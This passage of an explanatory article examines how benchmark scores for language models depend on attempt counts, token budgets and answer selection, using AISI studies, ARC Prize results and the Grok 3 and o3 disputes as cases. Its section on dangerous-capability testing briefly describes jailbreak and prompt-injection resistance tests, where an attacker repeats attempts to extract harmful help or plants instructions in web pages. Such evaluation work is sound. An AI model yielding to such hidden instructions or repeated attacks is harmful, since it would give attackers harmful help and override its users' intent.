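| 4 attempts of 1 million | 25% | 75% | 76% |
| 8 attempts of 0.5 million | 0.8% | 75% | 94% |

On the second problem, it makes no difference how the budget is divided, because the chance of success per token is constant and one long attempt is as likely to succeed as several short ones with the same total length. Long attempts do better when that chance rises as an attempt goes on, and short ones do better when it falls.

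In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) had ten model configurations answer 1,387 MATH problems ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 output tokens per attempt. For lower limits, they counted an answer only if the model had finished it within the limit. With a total budget of 4,096 tokens, one attempt solved 87.3% of problems on average, two attempts of 2,048 tokens solved 88.5%, four of 1,024 solved 80.2%, and eight of 512 solved 50.5%. Pass@10 rose from 0.4% with 128 tokens per attempt to 95.8% with 4,096.

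### The AISI study

In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a much larger comparison, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested agents, which work in many steps and often use tools. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. They also reused AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five, for a total of 12 different models.

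| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 command-line tasks | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software-engineering tasks | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced mathematics problems | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions, none multiple-choice | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 hacking challenges | 50 million |
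| The Last Ones | 1 simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps | 100 million |

The caps cover all the tokens a model reads and writes. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced older parts with a summary the model wrote, so a run could continue beyond the model's context limit.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback and five without, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Feedback showed whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. Runs with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. In runs without feedback, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A separate language model ended a run when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. The cybersecurity results come from five runs per task, all with feedback.

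Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where submissions after the first raised the share of successful runs by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. McFadyen and colleagues found no significant overall effect of feedback on eventual success on the other three main benchmarks.

### One long run against ten short ones

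McFadyen and colleagues compared long and repeated attempts by cutting the recorded runs off at B/k tokens and applying the usual pass@k estimator. The table gives averages over the six models. Both scores use the benchmark's full token cap as the total budget B, so each of the ten runs gets a tenth of it.

| Benchmark | One run (pass@1) | Ten short runs (pass@10) | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
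|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget into repeated attempts helps even at small budgets on the two benchmarks where the model answers questions without tools. On the other three, where the model builds up work with tools, ten runs overtake one only near the token cap. The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath is tiny in absolute terms, equal to about a third of a problem per model out of 12.

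The two scores come from methods that had the same token budget but did not use the same amount of it. Without feedback, 98.1% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 1.9% ran out of tokens. A single run with a 5-million-token cap could therefore stop after using a small part of it, while ten runs of up to 500,000 tokens each could use several times as much. Some of the 18.9-point gain probably comes from this extra computation. It would be fairer to compare the ten short runs with a system that restarts whenever a run stalls, until it has used the whole budget.

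The ten runs also mix the two feedback conditions, five with an answer key and five without. McFadyen and colleagues pooled them because a model makes its first submission before it receives any feedback, but the score also counts later submissions. The 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam therefore doesn't measure the performance of a system anyone would use.

Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. Kendall's τ between release date and gain ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on Terminal-Bench. With only six models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Gains could also shrink because newer models leave fewer problems unsolved, but that can't explain losses. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all scored lower on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, and so did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench.

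Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all six models. Their successors include Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. The *Humanity's First Exam* results above cover the still newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The trend suggests that long runs would suit these models even better, but the study did not test them.

### How the study counts a success

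A run counts as correct if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model had no feedback and later submitted a wrong answer. The study's pass@1 is therefore closer to coverage over the submissions in one run than to the accuracy of a single answer. The published gains imply that on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, the first submission was correct in about 24% of runs, and at least one submission was correct in about 33%. With feedback, at least one was correct in about 50%. The reported 41.7% is roughly the average of 33% and 50%.

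McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this rule matters by taking the runs that had no feedback and rescoring them on only the first or only the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The comparison between long and repeated runs had the same result under all three rules.

They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer there kept it. This explains why scoring the last submission changed nothing, but not the result for the first submission, since later submissions added 12.7 points on the same benchmark without feedback.

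In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best of a run's n submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues mention the pilot only in a footnote and give no figures, so it is weak evidence that users could obtain the reported scores.

GPT-4o-mini marked the answers on the two question-answering benchmarks, so grading errors are another concern. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted only one of 2,186 answers that two stronger models both marked wrong. At that rate, even 100 wrong submissions across ten runs would give an unsolved question less than a 5% chance of a false pass. Grading errors therefore can't account for the 18.9-point gain.

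The HealthBench results are more doubtful. Answers earn partial credit, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if its best score reached the median of 0.38, which is why pass@1 is close to 50%. The grader's errors, measured against the two stronger models, had a standard deviation of 0.239. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they go equally often in both directions, but pass@10 depends on the best of ten noisy scores, which is biased upward.

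If scoring errors were independent and normally distributed, the best of ten equally good answers would score 0.37 too high on average, almost as much as the pass mark. Answers to the same question partly share their errors, which reduces the effect, but noise could still explain a good part of the 28-point gain on HealthBench.

### What low caps hide

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much evaluators underestimate performance by stopping at the usual budgets. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro usually limit time or turns, so the team used its own runs to convert those limits into tokens. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase between the two budgets.

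| Benchmark | Usual budget, upper end | Cap in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

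Scores on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro seem to gain almost nothing from a larger budget. On Terminal-Bench, the usual budget was already close to the study's cap, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, performance had nearly levelled off. HealthBench scores hardly moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

A larger budget doesn't always help on cybersecurity tasks either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a substantially larger budget only negligibly improved one model's performance on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

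AISI's blog post about the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports larger gains for software engineering than the paper does. It gives increases of about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The blog post measures gains from 1 million tokens, while the paper starts from the upper end of the usual budget, 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The blog post's figures therefore include improvements that ordinary evaluations already capture.

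The percentages in the blog post are probably relative increases as well. On FrontierMath, the paper's gain of 11.7 points raises the average score from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. The figures in the two publications are therefore not comparable.

Low token caps cut off long tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person 60 times as long would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

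The cap therefore affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon for hacking challenges at 80% reliability is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

AISI also found that, among models released over the year before the post, the horizon grew about 60% faster at the higher budget, which corresponds to a doubling time about 38% shorter. Both sets of estimates come from curves fitted to cut-off runs, so the exact hours are uncertain.

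### Why long runs and repeated runs differ

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) offers an explanation based on individual tasks. An agent's average success rate across a benchmark tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. On a single task, however, the number of tokens needed for success varies little on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success is close to zero below a narrow range of budgets and climbs steeply within it.

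The first problem in the opening table behaves this way. Matching the 50% success rate of one 2-million-token attempt would take about 690 attempts of half a million tokens each, or nearly 350 million tokens in total. The benchmark average can still rise smoothly, because success rates rise steeply at different budgets for different tasks, and each budget increase makes a few more tasks solvable.

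This account favours long runs up to the budget a task needs. Beyond that point, a fresh start can be better. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, for up to 100 million tokens per session. They used 14 open-ended problems on which an agent can keep improving its score, such as packing shapes into a small space.

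Solutions were compared using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of 10 out of 11. If one group has ten times as many independent attempts as another of equal quality, the best attempt comes from the larger group 10 times out of 11. Repeated sampling therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, which provides a baseline for comparison.

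At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that in the results pooled over all problems. Liu, Mang and colleagues suggest this may be because an agent commits to an approach early and has increasing difficulty abandoning it.

On the packing problem Polyomino Packing, the agent Kimi Code fell below the yardstick at about 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. However, Liu, Mang and colleagues had to measure the agent's progress on that same problem to find the 38-million-token point, and the curve for the wider benchmark indicated a different budget.

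Runs can also combine length and repetition. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested this on competitive programming, starting from a model that solved about 34% of problems with roughly 60,000 tokens. The paper found that having the model repeatedly check and revise one answer beat generating separate answers at every token budget. The best results came from doing both, with 16 rounds of revision in each of up to 16 parallel attempts. Parallel attempts used tokens less efficiently but finished sooner.

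### Scores plotted against compute

If performance keeps rising with the budget, raising the cap until the score levels off is often too expensive. In the lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gives the example of a model that can work for months. The only certain way to learn what it can do after a month is to run it for a month. Brown therefore recommends plotting scores against compute or time. He makes the same proposal in the abstract of his ICML 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, where he argues that single scores obscure trends in both capability and safety.

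The argument is strongest for safety tests. According to the lecture, evaluators typically spend less than $100 testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, while a determined state could spend $10 million. Noam Brown also expects costs to fall quickly, so a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. If so, an expensive test now would give early warning of what many people could soon do cheaply.

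Fixed budgets have advantages too. A common cap lets evaluators compare many models on equal terms, and McFadyen and colleagues themselves recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets. A cap also limits the compute used. If every run in their main experiment had reached its cap, the six models would have used about 329 billion tokens. A cap close to ordinary use can also be more relevant, because someone who wants an answer within a minute learns little from a score that took 10 million tokens.

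Until recently, a low token cap also did little harm in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that older models usually stopped making progress early, so extra tokens mostly added cost. That changed with models released from November 2025, which needed between 10 and 50 million tokens for about 8% of AISI's tasks. A run with a 50-million-token cap cost only about $10 on average, but the costs add up because an evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

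However, a fixed token budget does not fix the amount of money spent. *OpenRUA* (2026) compares language models that control robots. Sonnet 5 had a lower price per token than Fable 5.1 but cost more per success ($93.30 versus $11.20), because it took many more turns and succeeded in fewer episodes (24.0% versus 75.0%).

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests choosing a token cap by cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the cap is low, because few runs succeed, and it rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The cap with the lowest cost per success gives buyers good value, but it is less suitable for safety testing because the model may need a much higher cap to solve its hardest tasks.

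The cap can also scale with the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bigger jobs take more tokens, just as they take people more hours, and proposes measuring an AI system's cost as a fraction of the human cost. A cap set this way would not cut off tasks just because they are long, but setting it requires a good estimate of how long each task takes a person.

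An evaluator who has enough tokens for some long runs can report both the score at a fixed budget and a curve of scores at every smaller budget. The curve requires no new runs, because the recorded runs can be cut off at lower limits, as McFadyen and colleagues did. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may be false if the model knows its budget and plans around it.

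### Predicting high-budget scores from cheap runs

Predicting the results of long runs from short ones is much harder than the reverse. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs with a limit of 1 million tokens could distinguish successive model generations. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.8 billion tokens in total. But new models also solve new tasks, which they found hard to predict. They conclude that evaluators will need to keep raising budgets.

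The difficulty arises partly because success on individual tasks rises steeply with budget, so a run that stops well below the budget a task needs looks like a run on an impossible task. On The Last Ones, every test below 30 million tokens would have shown no completed attacks. The benchmark also counts how many of the 32 steps an agent completes, which can help distinguish the two cases.

Extending a straight line is also risky. Going from Noam Brown's $100 test to his $10 million attack takes five tenfold increases in budget. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase, the average Terminal-Bench score would rise from 65.7% to more than 100%, so the gains must slow before then. AISI lists forecasting from cheaper runs as an open question and is developing methods for it.

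Predictions of pass@k can be far too high even within the range of recorded lengths. For 512-token attempts, Jiang and colleagues put their model's predicted success probabilities straight into the pass@k formula and got an average pass@10 of 90.1%, while the measured value was 51.4%. They then used a beta distribution, as Kazdan and colleagues did, to allow for prediction errors and variation between problems, and the prediction fell to 52.1%. They fitted this correction to ten attempts at each of 1,400 other problems, and it covers only lengths up to the 4,096 tokens they had recorded.

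## Reading and reporting a published score

A phrase such as "over five runs" can describe very different scores. If a model succeeds on 60% of attempts at every problem, its average over five runs is 60%, its chance of at least one success is 99%, and its chance of succeeding every time is 8%. A reader can usually identify the measure by asking five questions in this order:

1. How many attempts did the model make at each problem?
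2. Who or what chose among them? If nothing did, the score is an average or an all-correct rate.
3. Did the chooser see the reference answer or the hidden tests? If so, the score is pass@k. If not, it is best-of-N.
4. How long could each attempt be, and how did the evaluator count attempts that never finished?
5. Did the compared models get the same problems, number of attempts, selector, limits, tools and hardware?

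One run can contain more than one attempt. The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that makes tests that are easy for people and hard for models. The evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2, one of its puzzle sets, include only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two tries, a pass@2 standard (ARC Prize, 2025).

How unfinished attempts are counted can change a score a great deal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 at its highest reasoning setting. The model returned answers to 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back. The answers that came back first were more often correct, so the 82% probably overstated the model's ability. A later table in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI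 reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gives o3 60.8% at this setting.

Hardware can also affect a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources.

### Grok 3 and the missing vote

xAI announced Grok 3 on 19 February 2025. Its *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that the reasoning version scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 at "cons@64", a majority vote over 64 attempts. A chart in the announcement showed Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini ahead of o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model. OpenAI employees objected that the chart had no cons@64 score for o3-mini-high, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by Kowatek.

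Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures on both sides.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not on the chart |

The 86.6% comes from MathArena, an independent testing site. Vals AI got a similar 86.5% for o3-mini by averaging eight runs on each of the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

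Grok 3's 6.7-point lead over o3-mini-high on the chart came from voting, which added 16 points to its score. On single attempts, o3-mini-high was ahead of Grok 3 by 9.3 points and of Grok 3 mini by 4.6. The 4.6-point gap is less than one and a half problems out of 30, so it could be chance. The figures don't show which model would score highest if voting were used for all three, but o3-mini-high would have needed to solve at least 29 of the 30 problems to beat Grok 3.

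Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. Data Phoenix points out that xAI gave the advantage to its own model, while OpenAI had given it to the model it expected to lose. OpenAI had compared o3-mini-high on one attempt with its own older o1 model on a vote over several attempts.

The announcement answers some of the five questions. The model made 64 attempts, and a vote chose among them without using the reference answer. xAI describes the length of an attempt only as seconds to minutes of reasoning. The comparison does not treat the models equally. According to the TechCrunch article, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert added that nobody outside the companies knew how much it had cost to produce each model's best score. At equal attempt length, a vote over 64 attempts takes about 64 times as much compute as a single answer.

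### o3 before and after its release

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that the model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while every available model scored below 2%. Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a TechCrunch article republished by Business Ghana, adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

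Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more test-time compute or different problems. One version of the benchmark had 180 problems, and the version Epoch used had 290. The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 solved, so if the larger set contains all 180 older problems, the released model solved at most 29 of them, or 16%.

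Unlike the FrontierMath figure, ARC Prize's results for o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles, include sample counts. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for a preview version on 100 private puzzles, and the April 2025 analysis adds results for the released model.

| Version of o3 | Samples per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, lower compute | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% |
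| Preview, higher compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% |
| Released, medium reasoning | not stated | not stated | 53% |
| Released, low reasoning | not stated | not stated | 41% |

Each sample in the preview tests used about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra compute went to more samples rather than longer ones. Taking about 170 times as many samples raised the score by 11.8 points. ARC Prize doesn't know exactly how o3 combined its samples, but it later cited the higher-compute setting as an example of parallel sampling, in which a vote or similar procedure picks the answer.

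Less compute was only one reason the released o3 scored lower than the preview. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released version was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that users could not get the preview's level of compute. OpenAI had also trained the preview on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

Two scores for the same model can also differ widely when both count single attempts. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool. Epoch got 11% with its own software.

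OpenAI's 25% was therefore a plausible upper figure for an unreleased system, but not a forecast of what customers would get. Chen's statement mentioned the heavy compute but gave no number of attempts, selection method or token limit, so outsiders could not reproduce the score. Access to the problems was also a concern, because OpenAI had commissioned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

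### Reporting practice in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines nine evaluations in version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of repeats for each evaluation and labels four of the scores pass@1.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Runs of each task | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 210 |
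| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 198 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 200 |

In this table, pass@1 over three runs means avg@3, not at least one success in three. The small sets get more runs, but a Terminal-Bench score near 50% can still have a sampling error of up to 3.5 points. GDP.pdf, another evaluation in the index, is labeled "all-pass", which probably means that an answer must meet every item on a grading list, not that all five runs must succeed.

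ARC Prize plots each score against its cost. It argues that developers can raise accuracy by spending more on compute, so a score without a cost is "marketing, not science". Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each configuration once and often tests several reasoning levels. It calculates costs from public prices and keeps extra tools such as code execution switched off unless it says otherwise. A single run saves money but gives no direct measure of how much the score would vary between runs.

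For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, ARC Prize also labels scores by harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, with a minimal harness that works the same way for every company's models. With OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Either number alone would be misleading, because the first is suited to comparing companies and the second shows what the model can do with the features built for it.

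Published costs also need careful reading. The policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every GPT-6 Astra result in that post cost more than $17,000. With the minimal harness, the run with no reasoning cost nearly twice as much as the one with maximum reasoning, so readers cannot infer cost from the reasoning level. Unlike token counts, costs also depend on the price list used. ARC Prize listed the six-sample o3 preview at $200 per puzzle in one table and now lists it at $26, because it applied a different price list to the same tokens.

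Developers' own announcements vary more. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 labels most scores as averages over five trials at maximum effort, according to Digital Applied (2026). The competitors' scores in the card come from those companies' own publications, not from new runs. Vellum reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 29.0% for Opus 5, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. The 23.6-point lead is far too large to be sampling noise.

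A table that combines scores from different sources can look like a single experiment. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in the same week of September 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. In OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, groups of competitors' scores matched Anthropic's figures exactly, which suggests that OpenAI had copied them. Marie accepts such copying if the table names the source and the test conditions match, but the announcements only partly disclosed those conditions.

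Some companies sell parallel compute under a separate product name. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* explains that Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents at once and compares their answers. Its score is therefore closer to best-of-N than to pass@1. According to Scientific American, Heavy cost $300 a month when it launched in 2025, compared with $30 for Grok 4.

MathArena's test of the ordinary Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how to describe a best-of-N score fully. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, then judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and human graders marked only the winner. MathArena also reported a second run with a prompt that xAI suggested, and said this result was not directly comparable with other models' results. The two runs scored 12% and 21%.

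### Matching the measure to the decision

Once a reader knows what a score measures, the remaining issue is whether it matches the intended use.

| Intended use | Measure | Setting that should match the use |
|---|---|---|
| A person asks once and uses the answer | Average accuracy | Reasoning level and token limit |
| A product samples several answers and shows one | Best-of-N | N and the selector |
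| A system repeats the same job without supervision | All-correct rate | Number of repeats between human checks |
| A program searches until a reliable checker accepts something | Pass@k | Number of attempts the budget allows |

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that need to be consistent. For coding, Anthropic is often most interested in pass@1, because developers want a working solution on the first try. Anthropic also uses pass@k to find faulty tasks. If a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

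The all-correct rate describes repeats of the same task, and a varied workload needs a different calculation. Suppose an agent has p = 1 on half of its tasks and p = 0.9 on the other half, so its average accuracy is 95%. If it repeats one randomly chosen task ten times, the probability that it succeeds every time is 67%. If it does ten different randomly chosen tasks, the probability is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Average accuracy is enough for the second calculation, as long as the errors are independent.

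### Pass@k in dangerous-capability tests

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Pass@k suits many of these tests because an attacker can keep trying, may need only one success, and can often tell when an attempt has worked. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenge, for example, the model must find a secret string, and the system confirms whether it is correct.

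In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, compared how seven companies reported such tests. Anthropic used pass@30 for CTF challenges and pass@5 for some written virology questions. OpenAI used pass@12 for CTF challenges, a vote over 32 answers for multiple-choice biology questions, and often pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement. The institute found no mention of parallel attempts from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

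The companies' cyber scores were therefore not directly comparable. A model with p = 0.05 on every challenge would have a pass@12 of 46% and a pass@30 of 79%. Voting on multiple-choice questions makes sense because guessing would push pass@32 close to 100%. It also reflects the situation of a user who has no answer key.

Some newer assessments report how often a model succeeds as well as whether it ever does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both for CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long simulated attacks. The model succeeded on 59% of attempts on average and completed nine scenarios at least once, so its average on those nine was about 66%. Its successes were mostly repeatable, which makes the result more worrying than the nine completed scenarios alone would suggest. Irregular does not state the number of attempts per scenario, so the k for the 90% completion rate is unknown.

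When a model usually succeeds, its average success rate is more useful than pass@k because it can still show differences between models. Data Science Dojo reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials in a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. If every attempt had that same chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 99.8% of the time.

Tests of a model's defences use the all-correct rate. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker gets n attempts to obtain harmful help, and the model passes only if it withholds that help every time. The model's failure rate is the attacker's pass@n. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in outside content such as web pages. If attacks were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success would be 19% in 100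 attempts and 88% in 1,000.

Pass@k can still underestimate the danger, because a determined attacker may use better tools, make longer attempts and spend more money than the evaluator. A safety report should therefore give k, the limit on each attempt and the total cost, along with the average success rate.

### A reporting template

A small team can record most of what a reader needs in seven lines. The right-hand column shows an invented example in which a company compares two models for answering billing questions from a database.

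| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the score will help decide | Which model should answer billing questions |
| Problems and grader | Number, origin and marking method | 60 past questions; a program compares each result with a checked answer |
| Attempts | Number per problem and sampling settings | 16 per question, temperature 0.7 |
| Selector | What picks the answer and what it can see | Majority vote over 16 results, without the checked answers |
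| Limits | Token cap, tools and treatment of unfinished attempts | 8,000 tokens; read-only database access; unfinished attempts count as wrong |
| Equal treatment | Any difference between the models' tests | None; same questions, prompt and software |
| Cost | Tokens and money per answer | 3,000 tokens and $0.03 per attempt; $0.48 per voted answer |

In this invented test, model X answers 30 questions correctly on all 16 attempts, 12 questions on 12 attempts, 9 questions on 4 attempts, and 9 questions never. Model Y answers 38 questions correctly every time, 4 questions on half the attempts, and 18 questions never. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between the models, in percentage points, calculated from the differences on each question.

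| Measure (invented data) | Model X | Model Y | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (avg@16) | 68.8% | 66.7% | 1.9 |
| Majority vote over 16 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 2.8 |
| All-correct rate, k = 8 | 50.8% | 63.3% | 4.3 |
| Pass@8 | 84.4% | 70.0% | 4.5 |

If staff ask each question once, the test doesn't show which model is better, because the 2.1-point difference in average accuracy is close to its standard error. If the company runs the same questions every month without checking the answers, it should choose model Y, which is much more likely to get a question right eight times in a row. Model X's higher pass@8 would matter only if someone could easily pick out a correct answer from eight. Voting raises model X's accuracy by about 6 points but makes each answer cost 16 times as much, so the company should first test whether voting over fewer attempts gives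 most of the gain.
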